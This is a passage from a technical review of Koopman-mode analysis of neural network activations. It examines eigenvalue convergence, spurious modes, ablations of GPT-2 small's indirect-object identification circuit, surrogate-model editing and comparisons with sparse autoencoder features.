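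### Do the estimates converge as predicted?

Nobody knows the true eigenvalues for a real transformer, so Dhor and Chen measured the split-half distance at increasing sample sizes $M$. They drew the halves from different text sequences, because neighbouring tokens from one document could otherwise appear in both halves and make them look more alike. If the distance shrinks as $M^{-1/2}$, a log-log plot of distance against $M$ has a slope of −0.5.

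They compared their usual dictionary of principal components and cosines with a dictionary of coordinates along random directions. All the fits below use 32 observables at the middle layer.

| Model | Slope, usual dictionary | Slope, random directions | Largest sample as a multiple of the eigenvalue threshold (usual, random) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | −0.286 ± 0.007 | −0.290 ± 0.011 | 0.04, 3.03 |
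| Gemma-2-2B | −0.329 ± 0.024 | −0.240 ± 0.025 | 0.05, 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | −0.506 ± 0.031 | −0.406 ± 0.030 | 0.23, 0.05 |

The distance fell steadily in all three models, but only Qwen3-8B-Base matched the predicted rate. At GPT-2 small's rate, halving the distance takes about 11 times as much data, rather than the predicted four times.

Dhor and Chen add two caveats to the Qwen result. First, the slope of −0.506 is for the largest error among the 32 eigenvalues, which is the quantity in the theorem. The median error had a slope of −0.338 and the mean error −0.375, so the eigenvalues as a whole did not converge at the predicted rate. In GPT-2 small, all three slopes were about −0.29. Second, passing the threshold sample size was neither necessary nor sufficient for reaching the predicted rate. Qwen3-8B-Base reached it with less than a quarter of its threshold, while GPT-2 small with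 random directions did not, even with three times its threshold.

Convergence is also weak evidence that a dictionary is good, because the estimates from almost any regression converge as the sample grows. In GPT-2 small, the eigenvalues from random directions converged as fast as those from the usual dictionary.

Dhor and Chen tested several explanations for the slow convergence in the smaller models. Taking one, two, four or eight samples from each document made no consistent difference, so correlation within documents is probably not the cause.

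Extreme values could also have distorted the fit, since a few huge activations can dominate an average. An alternative method, which averages each of 24 blocks of data and combines the averages with a type of median, gave nearly the same distances as the ordinary fit in seven of eight combinations of model, layer and dictionary. Cosines always lie between −1 and 1, and in GPT-2 small, the whitened observables as a whole had few extreme values. The exception was layer 18 of Qwen3-8B-Base, where the observables had an excess kurtosis of 50.7 (a measure of extreme values that is 0 for a normal distribution). There, the median method gave a slope of −0.349, compared with −0.289 for the ordinary fit.

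That last number conflicts with the main result. It is a much shallower slope than the −0.506 from the ordinary fit at the same layer, layer 18, where even random directions gave −0.406. The heavy-tail test required samples large enough to divide into blocks, so the range of sample sizes may explain some of the difference, but Dhor and Chen don't discuss it. The best evidence for the predicted rate comes from this one layer of one model, and the layer also clearly breaks the theorem's assumption about extreme values.

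In Dhor and Chen's check on artificial data with many extreme values, the median method had a slope of −0.286 and the ordinary fit had a slope of −0.405. They say this is the separation they predicted. That is also puzzling, because a steeper slope means faster convergence, so the ordinary fit did better by the measure they used for Qwen3-8B-Base.

The preferred explanation is that the smaller models had too little data relative to their thresholds. Across 30 combinations of model, dictionary and size, the median slope steepened from −0.31 to −0.53 as the sample approached and passed the threshold. However, the rank correlation was only −0.28, and both series from Qwen3-8B-Base showed the opposite trend.

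Larger dictionaries converge more slowly. In GPT-2 small, the slope went from −0.504 with 8 observables to −0.239 with 128. The distance itself also grew with dictionary size, though less than the theorem allows. Adding observables can bring a dictionary closer to being invariant, but it makes the eigenvalues harder to estimate.

### What more data cannot fix

All these tests take both halves of the data from WikiText-103 and use the same dictionary for both. They show whether more text of the same kind would change the eigenvalues, but not whether computer code, another language or another dictionary would.

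Changing the dictionary, like whitening, leaves the eigenvalues unchanged if the new observables have the same span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. For example, one can replace $x_1$ and $x_2$ with their sum and difference. This is what Dhor and Chen mean when they call the spectrum coordinate-free. Adding an observable, removing one, or drawing a new set of cosines generally changes the span, so the eigenvalues are not guaranteed to stay the same.

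In the example from the beginning of the report, where $x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1$ and $x_2 \to 0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2$, leaving a function out of the dictionary can lose an eigenvalue. With $x_1^2$ in the dictionary, the eigenvalues are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.81. Without it, the fit gives only 0.9 and 0.5 if the recorded values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and spread evenly around zero.

Now suppose the states come from systems that have already run for many steps. Since $x_2 - 3.226\,x_1^2$ shrinks much faster than $x_1^2$, $x_2$ is almost exactly $3.226\,x_1^2$ in these states. The next value of $x_2$ is then about $0.81\,x_2$, and the fit gives 0.9 and 0.81.

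The rule and the dictionary are the same in both cases, but one eigenvalue has changed from 0.5 to 0.81. More data of either kind would make each estimate more precise but wouldn't bring the two closer together. The split-half test wouldn't reveal the problem, because two halves of the same dataset would agree. With $x_1^2$ in the dictionary, both datasets would give all three eigenvalues, as long as the second had at least slight scatter around the curve.

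If the dictionary were exactly invariant, any sufficiently varied data would generally give the same modes. Otherwise, the best linear fit depends on the dataset. Brunton and colleagues point out that a system with several resting states may need different expansions in different regions, even for an observable as simple as the state itself.

Kayal and Dashti's topic fingerprints rely on modes differing between topics. However, these differences don't have to come from different dynamics. Each fit keeps only the 100 leading directions of a topic's states, so two topics could have different modes even if a single linear map described both perfectly.

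Dhor and Chen recognise that more data cannot remove the bias from a dictionary that is not invariant. In their main comparison, their usual dictionary's predictions of the next observables were off by 30 per cent of the observables' size in GPT-2 small, 18 per cent in Gemma-2-2B and 15 per cent in Qwen3-8B-Base. They bound the resulting error in $A$ by a multiple of the size of the misfit divided by $\eta$, but they don't estimate how far the eigenvalues are from those of the Koopman operator. They say that results from one family of dictionaries are uniform across collections of text, though their convergence tests use only one collection.

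Brain recordings show how much the dictionary can matter. *ResKoopNet* (2025) compared four methods on neural activity in five mice watching videos. A dictionary learned by a neural network gave eigenfunctions that grouped the recordings by video, while eigenfunctions from Hankel-DMD, which uses time-delayed measurements as observables, showed no clear grouping. Someone who had tried only Hankel-DMD might have concluded that the dynamics did not depend on the video.

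For maps from prompts to responses, the dictionary may account for the whole pattern of singular values. Chowdhury and colleagues show that if the model is deterministic and responses are weighted by how often the prompts produce them, the full operator is an isometry, so it never changes the size of an observable. All its singular values are then 1. Their theory implies that, apart from errors due to limited data, they measured values below 1 only because the embeddings contain a small part of all possible observables. The singular values can still be useful for comparing tasks, but they depend on both the embeddings and the model.

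### Spurious eigenvalues

Some eigenvalues from a fit may be far from every value in the Koopman operator's spectrum, even with unlimited data. Chowdhury and colleagues call this spectral pollution and say it typically results from a poor choice of dictionary.

Suppose a counter moves around a ring of ten positions, one per step. It returns to position 1 every ten steps, and all the true eigenvalues have magnitude 1. Now suppose the only observable is 1 when the counter is at position 1 and 0 everywhere else. Whenever the observable is 1, its next value is 0, so least squares gives an eigenvalue of 0, which wrongly suggests that what the observable measures disappears for good after one step.

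Residual DMD, which Colbrook and Townsend introduced in 2021, can detect such errors. For each fitted eigenvalue $\lambda$ and its eigenfunction $\varphi$, it computes the root-mean-square size of $\varphi(F(x)) - \lambda\,\varphi(x)$ relative to that of $\varphi(x)$, the kind of residual that Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues use. *Residual Dynamic Mode Decomposition* (2022) applied the method to fluid flows and notes that spurious modes occur regularly in turbulence. *Generalized Stochastic Resilience for Early Warning Signals Based on Koopman Operator* (2025) describes the method as a way to judge how reliable each pair is. In the ring, $\lambda$ is 0, and $\varphi(F(x))$ and $\varphi(x)$ are each 1 at one position out of ten. The residual is therefore 1, which shows that the eigenvalue is wrong.

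An ordinary fit uses the average products of the observables' current values with each other and with their next values. Residual DMD also uses the average products of the next values with each other, which include the part outside the dictionary's span that the ordinary fit discards. As the sample grows, the estimated residual converges to the residual for the full Koopman operator, so the method can detect a poor dictionary even when the missing observable is unknown.

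*Residual-Guided Dictionary Learning for Spectrally Accurate Koopman Approximation* (2026) treats a small residual as direct evidence that $\lambda$ is close to the spectrum. For a non-normal operator, the residual can be small even when $\lambda$ is quite far from the spectrum. The matrix above with $e = 0$ has eigenvalues 0.9 and 0.5. For the observable $x_2 + 0.02\,x_1$ and a candidate eigenvalue of 0.7, the observable's next value is $0.7\,x_2 + 0.018\,x_1$, which differs from 0.7 times its present value by only $0.004\,x_1$. If the states are spread equally in all directions, the residual is 0.004, although 0.7 is not an eigenvalue. Fits to transformers are also non-normal, so a small residual would not be enough to confirm an eigenvalue.

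The residual should also be computed on new data. If there are fewer samples than observables, the matrix can fit the samples perfectly, which makes every residual on them 0. This is a risk in Kim, Taniguchi and colleagues' fits to LLaMA-2-7B, which have far fewer distinct states than dimensions.

Their work is nonetheless the closest thing to residual DMD applied to a transformer's activations across layers. *ReLaX* (2025) describes residual DMD for language models' hidden states as they change over a long text, with tokens as time steps. It discusses the method as background to learning a dictionary, and notes that the residuals are available only after choosing the observables and computing the spectrum.

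Dhor and Chen report how well their dictionaries predict overall, but not a residual for each eigenvalue. Computing these residuals would require little extra work, because they already have the activations and the fitted matrices. After subtracting the effect of attention, they could check which eigenvalues have small residuals on new text. A small residual would still not make a mode meaningful, because even a constant observable would have one.

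### Comparing different networks

If eigenvalues depended on the network and not on the procedure used to compute them, researchers might use them to test whether different networks work in similar ways, a question known as universality. Dhor and Chen propose treating two networks as different if their eigenvalues are further apart than sampling error can explain. They measure this error with the split-half distance.

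The test compared GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B, Qwen3-8B-Base and three copies of Pythia-160M at three depths. The Pythia copies differ only in their random starting weights. The test classified the models as distinct in all 36 comparisons between different kinds of model, but also in all nine comparisons between Pythia copies. It would therefore probably classify almost any two separately trained networks as distinct.

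Dhor and Chen blame the dictionaries. They build a separate one for each network, and none is exactly invariant, so each fit has its own bias. The split-half distance does not include this bias, because both halves use the same dictionary. The explanation is reasonable, but they don't test it. The copies may also have learned layer maps with truly different eigenvalues, since the theory does not require networks trained from different starting weights to have the same spectrum.

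The distances partly distinguish copies from different models. When distance is measured by the largest eigenvalue error, a random pair of copies is closer together than a random pair of different models 75 per cent of the time. With a measure that depends less on a single eigenvalue, the figure is 84 per cent, and it reaches 97 per cent at the middle layers. By that measure, the median distance at the middle layers was 3.9 times the split-half distance for copies and 9.2 times for different models.

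The 97 per cent is based on only three pairs of copies and twelve pairs of different models, and nine of those twelve include a copy of Pythia. Dhor and Chen conclude that the eigenvalues separate architecture from seed, at least in relative terms. But the copies share their training data and size as well as their architecture, so any of these could explain why they are closer. GPT-2 small has the same number of layers and residual stream size as Pythia-160M, so reporting the distances between those two separately would help rule out size.

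Dhor and Chen recommend using the distances between retrained copies as the baseline for future comparisons. This would take a lot of compute for large models, which developers rarely train more than once. A first step that takes less compute would be to fit one network several times with newly drawn cosines and compare the eigenvalues. The network and the text would stay the same, so any differences beyond the split-half distance would have to come from the dictionary.

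## Do the modes predict what happens when one intervenes on the network?

Recordings of a network running normally cannot fully determine how it would respond to a change. For example, if two coordinates of the state are equal in every recording, a model that relies on the first fits as well as one that relies on the second. Finding out which model is right requires changing one of the coordinates in the network itself.

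Few studies in this literature intervene on the network. Kayal and Dashti's evidence for topic fingerprints, for instance, is entirely correlational. In the main test, Dhor and Chen removed modes from one language model and measured its performance on one task. Aswani and Jabari edited a linear model that imitates a classifier, not the classifier itself.

### The task

Ablation means removing part of a network's activity during a run and measuring how the output changes. Dhor and Chen did this while GPT-2 small performed indirect-object identification (IOI). A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should be completed with "Mary". Before computing probabilities, a language model gives every possible next token a score called a logit. Dhor and Chen measured success by the logit of the right name minus the logit of the other name. Over 4,096 prompts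 built from 15 sentence templates, this difference was 3.23 before any ablation, which makes the right name about 25 times as likely as the wrong one, because $e^{3.23} \approx 25$.

Interpretability researchers like this task because they know a lot about how GPT-2 small solves it. Each attention block has several heads, which independently move information between token positions. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced the behaviour to a few groups of heads. Some detect that "John" occurs twice. S-inhibition heads then stop the name-mover heads from attending to "John", and the name movers copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. If Koopman modes were features of the computation, one would hope that some corresponded to these steps.

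### Removing modes from GPT-2 small

For this test, Dhor and Chen used a dictionary of 128 observables at layer 9 of 12. They ranked the modes by their contribution to the logit difference, converted them to directions in the residual stream, and removed the subspace spanned by the top-ranked directions. They did the same with principal components and with random directions. The odds in the table are calculated from the remaining logit differences.

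| Directions removed | Loss with 8 removed | Odds on the right name | Loss with 32 removed | Odds on the right name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 60% | 3.6 to 1 | 67% | 2.9 to 1 |
| Koopman modes | 25% | 11 to 1 | 41% | 6.7 to 1 |
| Random directions | at most 7% | at least 20 to 1 | at most 7% | at least 20 to 1 |

The modes did much better than random directions, but random directions are a weak control. Eight random directions in a 768-dimensional space account for only about 1 per cent of the activations' variance on average. The modes come from a dictionary built largely on the leading principal components, so almost any eight directions from it would account for far more. A better control would be random combinations of the same 128 mode directions. If those did as well as the modes, the eigendecomposition would have contributed nothing.

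Principal components have a similar advantage over the modes. By definition, the leading eight capture more variance than any other eight directions, so removing them changes the state the most. The damage also may not be specific to names. Dhor and Chen don't report how the same ablations affected other tasks, or how large the effects were relative to the variance removed.

Ablation can also understate what a direction does. *Interpretability in the Wild* found backup name movers, attention heads that normally do not copy the name but start copying it when the regular name movers are ablated. GPT-2 small has more layers after layer 9, and these could compensate for an ablation there.

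All of this concerns a single small model and one selection of modes, which would probably be different with a new sample of text.

### Do the modes line up with the heads?

Dhor and Chen also checked whether a few modes could account for the directions in which the known heads write. They added modes one at a time, always choosing the one that most improved an alignment score, with a target of 0.8. After 96 of the 128 modes, the score was 0.260 for name movers, 0.311 for S-inhibition heads, and 0.298 for induction heads, which also help to detect the repeated name. A random subspace would score 0.125.

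They conclude that the modes don't resolve the circuit, which seems right, but the target of 0.8 may have been impossible to reach. The random score equals 96/768, which suggests that the score is the average share of the heads' write directions that lies within the chosen modes. Each head in GPT-2 small can write in at most 64 directions. The main name movers include heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, according to a GPT-5 answer reproduced in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026). Together, these two heads can write in 128 directions, and 96 modes can cover at most 75 per cent of those. If the score does work this way and includes all the write directions, no set of 96 directions could have reached 0.8.

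IOI is also an unfavourable test for EDMDc. The circuit relies mainly on attention heads, but EDMDc treats their output as an external input, so we have little reason to expect its modes to match what the heads write. A behaviour that depends mainly on MLP blocks would be a fairer test.

### Predicting further ahead

Dhor and Chen suspected that principal components are good at describing one layer's state, while modes are good at describing what carries over to later layers. If so, the advantage of principal components should shrink as the predicted layer gets further away. To test this, they reduced the state at one layer to its coordinates along 8 to 64 chosen directions, then fitted the best linear map from those coordinates to the full state $k$ layers later.

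The error was scaled so that the best possible choice of directions scores 0 and a random choice scores 1. On this scale, principal components had a lower error than the modes by 0.48 at a distance of one layer and by 0.12 at nine layers. The gap shrank steadily for each of the six starting layers, so the trend doesn't come from mixing different layers. Without the scaling, the ratio of the modes' error to the principal components' error fell from 1.69 to 1.05.

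Principal components were therefore still slightly ahead at the greatest distance. Dhor and Chen say that the advantage of principal components shrinks but does not reverse, and that they have not shown that modes are better at any distance. Their abstract links the 4.1-fold decline to the IOI result, but the decline comes from this prediction test, which did not involve removing anything from the network.

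They tried two causal versions. The first removed the directions at every layer from layer 9 onwards, so that nothing could carry them forward. With 32 directions, the loss was 27 per cent for modes and 34 per cent for principal components, compared with 34 and 44 per cent when they removed the directions at layer 9 only. When the ablation started at earlier layers, it eliminated the whole effect with either set of directions. The second version used the logit lens, which reads a prediction directly from an intermediate layer, and it also failed to distinguish modes from principal components. They blame the small number of layers in GPT-2 small.

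The losses of 34 and 44 per cent should match the 41 and 67 per cent from the main test, which also removed 32 directions at layer 9, but they don't, and the paper doesn't explain why. It is also puzzling that removing the directions at more layers did less damage than removing them at one. A possible reason is that some later heads, which *Interpretability in the Wild* calls negative name movers, push the model away from the right name, so blocking their output would help the model.

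### The dissociation theorem

To explain why modes and principal components differ, Dhor and Chen prove what they call a dissociation theorem. It concerns a system that repeats the step $\Psi_{\ell+1} = A\Psi_\ell + Bu_\ell$, where every eigenvalue of $A$ is below 1 in magnitude and the inputs are unrelated from one step to the next. The states settle into a stable spread, whose covariance matrix $\Sigma$ satisfies

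$$\Sigma = A\Sigma A^\top + B\,G_u B^\top$$

Here $G_u$ is the covariance of the inputs, and the principal directions are the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$. By the theorem, if all the principal directions are also modes of $A$, and the eigenvalues of $A$ are all different, then $A$ is normal.

A covariance matrix always has a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors. If those are also the modes of $A$, then $A$ has a full set of perpendicular modes, which makes it normal. So when the modes of $A$ are not perpendicular, they must differ from the covariance eigenvectors. The modes are not perpendicular in any of Dhor and Chen's three models, whose condition numbers in this analysis range from 38.2 for Gemma-2-2B to 494.7 for Qwen3-8B-Base.

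A small example shows how much, or how little, this implies. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.9 & 2 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

and add independent noise of variance 1 to each coordinate at every step. Solving for the covariance gives

$$\Sigma \approx \begin{pmatrix} 79.3 & 2.4 \\ 2.4 & 1.3 \end{pmatrix}$$

The directions, as angles from the first axis, are:

| | Angle | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Modes | 0° (eigenvalue 0.9) | −11.3° (eigenvalue 0.5) |
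| Principal directions | 1.8° (98% of the variance) | 91.8° (2% of the variance) |

The theorem holds because the two modes are 11.3 degrees apart, while the principal directions are perpendicular. But the leading principal direction is less than 2 degrees from the slow mode, so removing either would have almost the same effect. Only the minor principal direction is far from both modes.

Dhor and Chen also show that the angle between a principal direction and the nearest mode can grow to 90 degrees as the modes become less perpendicular. If we replace the 2 in the matrix with 100, the condition number rises to about 500, close to their figure for Qwen3-8B-Base. They calculate that the minor principal direction is then 89.7 degrees from the nearest mode. But the leading principal direction is only 0.04 degrees from the slow mode, and the minor one holds less than a thousandth of a per cent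 of the variance. The ablation test compared modes with leading principal components, so the large angle doesn't explain the difference between 60 and 25 per cent.

The modes and principal components can also differ when $A$ is normal. If $A$ is diagonal, with entries 0.9 and 0.5, and the noise in the two coordinates has a correlation of 0.5, then the modes are the axes, but the leading principal direction is 12.4 degrees from the nearest mode, further than in the non-normal example. One should therefore expect modes and principal components to differ in almost any system.

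Whitening makes the theorem even harder to apply to the experiment. Dhor and Chen's whitened observables vary almost equally in all directions, so they have no clear principal directions. The principal components in the ablation test come from the residual stream, and converting the modes to that space changes the angles between the modes. Dhor and Chen acknowledge that the theorem supplies a mechanism for the experiment rather than a literal model of it.

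They also acknowledge that the theorem does not establish which set is more useful. In their conclusion, they nevertheless claim that the modes fail to resolve the circuit "in exactly the way a non-normal realisation must". The theorem would still hold if the modes had removed 60 per cent of the logit difference and the principal components 25 per cent, so it does not imply that the modes must fail.

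### What it takes to remove a mode

When modes are not perpendicular, removing a mode is different from removing its direction. In the two-coordinate example, the slow mode is $(1, 0)$ and its eigenfunction is $x_1 + 5x_2$. The state $(0, 1)$ has no component along $(1, 0)$, so projecting out that direction leaves the state unchanged. But the eigenfunction equals 5 at this state, so the state contains five units of the slow mode. Subtracting them gives $(-5, 1)$, which is about five times as long as the original state.

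Dhor and Chen describe removing the span of the modes, which sounds like projecting out directions. If so, they may have left much of each mode in place. But subtracting the modes properly can produce very large states that never occur in normal text.

The same distinction affects the prediction test. In the example, the present state influences the distant future only through $x_1 + 5x_2$. Reading the state along the slow mode gives $x_1$ alone, which accounts for 77 per cent of the variance in that quantity. The leading principal component also accounts for 77 per cent, while the eigenfunction accounts for all of it. If Dhor and Chen read the state along modes, the modes and principal components should predict about equally well at long distances. Repeating the test with eigenfunctions might give the reversal they were looking for.

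Even with a perfect dictionary, subtracting a mode's contribution from the state may also fail to remove the mode if the observables are nonlinear. In the exact system from the start of the report, with $x_1 \to 0.9\,x_1$ and $x_2 \to 0.5\,x_2 + x_1^2$, the mode with eigenvalue 0.81 has eigenfunction $x_1^2$ and appears in the state as $3.226\,x_1^2$ in the second coordinate. Subtracting that amount from $x_2$ leaves the mode fully present, because $x_1$ has not changed and so neither has $x_1^2$. The subtraction instead changes the mode with eigenvalue 0.5, whose eigenfunction is $x_2 - 3.226\,x_1^2$.

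From the state $(1, 0)$, this ablation gives $(1, -3.226)$. If the mode were gone, $x_2$ would then halve to −1.613, but its next value is $-1.613 + 1 = -0.613$. Removing the mode requires changing $x_1$, which also changes the mode with eigenvalue 0.9. Dictionaries that contain cosines of the state have the same problem, since there may be no state in which one mode is missing and the others are unchanged.

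### A proposed calculus of interventions

Dhor and Chen also propose a way to calculate the effects of interventions without running the network. They use their theorem about a repeated matrix, by which a change $\delta$ in the observables becomes $A^m\delta = \sum_k \lambda_k^m\,\Pi_k\,\delta$ after $m$ layers, so each mode's part of the change grows or shrinks separately.

In the two-coordinate example, adding $(0, 1)$ to the state adds $(5, 0)$ of the slow mode and $(-5, 1)$ of the fast one. After three steps, these components become $(3.645, 0)$ and $(-0.625, 0.125)$. Their sum is $(3.02, 0.125)$, about three times the size of the original change.

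Several standard interventions fit this scheme:

- Activation patching replaces the state with one from another prompt, so $\delta$ is the difference between their observables.
- Mean ablation replaces the state with an average state.
- Path patching, in this version, keeps only the parts of $\delta$ that belong to chosen modes.
- Attribution patching adds a matrix that converts the final change into an estimated change in the output, such as the logit difference.

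The calculus gives the correct result for the nonlinear example if one computes $\delta$ from the altered state. Moving from $(1, 0)$ to $(1, -3.226)$ changes the three observables by $(0, -3.226, 0)$. After one step, this difference becomes $(0, -1.613, 0)$. Without the change, $x_2$ would have been 1 after that step, so the prediction is $1 - 1.613 = -0.613$.

If the calculus worked on transformers, one fit could replace many experiments. Dhor and Chen have not compared its predictions with measured patching effects, and they call that comparison the natural next experiment. Their illustration uses an artificial system with 12 modes that rotate without growing or shrinking. In a real transformer, a product of different matrices would have to replace the power of $A$, attention would respond to the intervention, and errors would accumulate over layers.

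The closest existing evidence comes from *As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge*, in which a 32-dimensional linear model of GPT-2-large predicted the effects of added vectors within a given context. This doesn't show that the modes of an EDMDc fit can predict those effects.

Dhor and Chen describe their calculus as complete, but this depends on how they define an intervention. They require that intervening and then taking a step gives the same result as taking the step and then intervening. Only interventions that rescale each mode separately satisfy this condition, so the completeness follows from the definition. Setting a coordinate to zero, one of the most common ablations in interpretability research, can fail the condition. In the two-coordinate example, setting $x_2$ to zero before the step gives $(0.9\,x_1, 0)$, while doing it afterwards gives $(0.9\,x_1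 + 2x_2, 0)$.

They also claim that two networks with the same eigenvalues are indistinguishable under simple interventions. The diagonal matrix with entries 0.9 and 0.5 has the same eigenvalues as the two-coordinate example but responds differently to the same intervention. Adding $(0, 1)$ to the state changes the next state by $(0, 0.5)$ for the diagonal matrix and by $(2, 0.5)$ for the original example. Equal eigenvalues guarantee something much weaker, that the two collections of allowed rescalings have the same algebraic structure.

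### Editing a model of the network

Aswani and Jabari instead use a neural network to learn the observables. Their Koopman autoencoder has an encoder that turns a state into observables, a matrix $K$ that advances the observables, and a decoder that turns them back into a state. They use it as a surrogate, a model that stands in for part of the original network.

The original networks were two small classifiers with four residual blocks each, one trained on Yin-Yang and the other on MNIST. The surrogate learned to predict the state just before the final layer from the state after the first layer. Before training it, Aswani and Jabari centred and rescaled the states and rotated them to align the two layers as closely as possible. The encoder turned 784 numbers into 800 observables for MNIST, and 10 numbers into 20 for Yin-Yang.

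They trained the encoder, matrix and decoder together, using a loss with four terms:

- the error when the decoder rebuilds a state directly from its observables
- the error when $K$ predicts the later observables from the earlier ones
- the error in the later state after decoding that prediction
- a penalty for changing the geometry of the states, intended to preserve the distances between them.

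As printed, the last term compares the length of each state with the length of its list of observables. Matching these lengths would not be enough to preserve distances, because two lists could have the same lengths as their states but be closer together than the states are.

The matrix is written as $K = \exp(G/k)^k$, where $G$ is learned. This divides the jump between the two layers into $k$ equal steps, so the surrogate can produce states in between. Aswani and Jabari decoded these states and counted the clusters they formed. The count fell from step to step, as it does from block to block in the original MNIST network, although the surrogate was not trained on the intermediate blocks. This is encouraging but weak evidence that the surrogate and the network follow the same path. The surrogate has to end with well-separated classes, and the number of clusters would fall along many smooth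 paths to that endpoint. Comparing the surrogate's intermediate states with the network's would test this more directly.

The surrogates were accurate at the task itself. Passing their output to the original final layer gave 98.75 per cent accuracy on Yin-Yang, compared with 99.31 per cent for the original network, and 98.53 per cent on MNIST, compared with 99.03 per cent.

Aswani and Jabari then edited $K$ to make the surrogate forget one class. They collected the observables of that class at the later layer and used the inverse of $K$ to find the earlier observables that lead to them. They chose new targets for those earlier observables, such as the cluster for the digit 9 instead of the cluster for 4. They used EMMET, an algorithm designed for editing transformer weights, to compute a new matrix that sends those earlier observables to their new targets while changing the other outputs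 as little as possible.

| Dataset | Class to forget | Accuracy on that class before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 99.23% | 0% |
| MNIST | 4 | 98.29% | 0% |
| MNIST | 7 | 98.01% | 0% |
| Yin-Yang | Yin | 98.78% | 85.01% |
| Yin-Yang | Yang | 98.27% | 78.88% |
| Yin-Yang | Dots | 99.97% | 62.52% |

The edit worked completely on MNIST and poorly on Yin-Yang. Aswani and Jabari attribute the difference to the tight clusters that the MNIST classifier forms just before its final layer. The Yin-Yang classifier separates its classes, but the states within each class remain spread out, so it is harder to redirect a whole class at once. They report that editing did not harm the remaining classes, but they do not give separate accuracies for them.

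These results provide little information about the original networks, whose weights stayed the same. With the surrogate bypassed, the classifier would still recognise the digit 4. The edit also required no knowledge of the intermediate computation. The MNIST classes form tight clusters just before the final layer, so one could make the classifier forget the digit 4 by sending everything in its cluster to the cluster for 9. The edit didn't use modes or eigenvalues either. It replaced the whole matrix, and Aswani and Jabari leave open whether analysing the spectrum would reveal anything about the original mechanism.

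A surrogate's internal directions are also partly arbitrary. *Unfolding Generative Flows with Koopman Operators* (2025) trains a similar linear model to imitate a generative network and proves that its observables are identifiable only up to an invertible linear transformation. Such a transformation preserves the eigenvalues but can change the distances between observables, so an editing method that minimises distances could choose a different edit. Aswani and Jabari's geometric penalty narrows the range of possible transformations but still allows rotations.

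To learn about the original network, one would have to carry the edit back to it. For example, one could edit the surrogate's intermediate observables, decode the result into a state, insert that state at the corresponding block of the classifier, and run the remaining layers. If the classifier gave the answer the surrogate predicted, including for changes unlike any in the training data, the surrogate would have captured something about how the network computes.

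## How do Koopman modes compare with the features of sparse autoencoders?

Dhor and Chen turned to Koopman analysis because sparse autoencoders often learn different features when retrained on the same activations. Whether Koopman modes can replace those features depends first on what each method is fitted to do.

### What each method optimises

An autoencoder's encoder turns a state $x$ into a long list of numbers $z(x)$, nearly all of them zero. A matrix $D$ then rebuilds the state from that list, with one column per feature. The classic version minimises

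$$\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x - D\,z(x)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert z(x)\rVert_1\right]$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, called an L1 penalty, adds up the absolute values of the entries in $z(x)$ and pushes most of them to zero. The newer TopK version drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest entries. Both versions depend on only one layer, so changing every later layer of the network would not change the best autoencoder.

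EDMDc starts from a fixed dictionary and minimises the error in predicting the next layer's observables, with no term for sparsity. Neither its objective nor a sparse autoencoder's has a term for meaning. People hope that sparsity will lead to meaningful features, because a direction that is active on one input in 200 is usually easier to describe than one that is active on all of them.

With enough varied data, least squares has a single solution, so fitting EDMDc twice to the same data gives the same modes. An autoencoder's loss has many local minima, and which one training reaches depends partly on the random starting weights. Some of EDMDc's stability therefore comes from fixing the dictionary in advance rather than from the dynamics. A fair comparison would redraw the random cosines in EDMDc's dictionary when changing the autoencoder's seed.

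### Too few modes?

Dhor and Chen's fits have one mode per observable, for a total of 32 or 128 modes, while the public autoencoders for the same models have between 16,000 and 65,000 features. Complex modes come in pairs, so 128 modes may amount to only 64 separate parts.

Modes are also active on practically every input, because the amount of a mode is a weighted sum of all the observables, and observables such as coordinates and cosines are almost never exactly zero. By contrast, a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 entries and $k = 64$ uses 0.4 per cent of its entries on each input.

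This fits badly with the superposition hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues studied in 2022. According to this hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that aren't perpendicular. The features interfere with each other, but the interference does little harm if only a few are active at once.

Suppose a network stores three features in a plane, along directions $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$ that are 120 degrees apart. Only one feature is active at a time, and the next layer scales them by 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, respectively. No matrix acting on the two coordinates can do this. The three directions add up to zero, so a matrix that scales the first two correctly must send $d_3$ to $-(1.2\,d_1 + 0.9\,d_2)$, not $0.5\,d_3$.

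A nonlinear dictionary with the observables $\max(0,\ d_i^\top x)$, one for each of the three directions, solves the problem. When only one feature is active, its observable equals its amount and the other two are zero. The step is then a diagonal matrix with entries 1.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and its modes are the three features. So the number of modes can exceed the number of dimensions, and superposition is an objection to small dictionaries more than to Koopman theory.

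Using thousands of observables would create another problem. A single layer probably leaves most features almost unchanged, so thousands of eigenvalues would lie close to 1. If two features have the same eigenvalue, any mixture of them is also a mode, and the fit doesn't determine which mixture is right. Sparsity can separate these features if they are active on different inputs. It can't separate two features that always occur together, but dynamics could if the layer scales them differently.

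### Different seeds, different features

Paulo and Belrose (*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025) trained sparse autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights, then matched their features one to one. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (*Position*, 2025) and Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) instead reported the average similarity of matched decoder vectors. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 for their main test and estimated how often each feature reappears. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95 per cent of the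 other runs and unstable if in at most 5 per cent.

| Study | Model | Entries | Agreement between seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | 131,000 | 30% shared |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | 32,768 | 42% shared |
| Song and colleagues | Pythia-160M, TopK | 16,384 | Average similarity 0.80 |
| Nelson and colleagues | Pythia-160M, TopK | 4,096 | Average similarity 0.81 |
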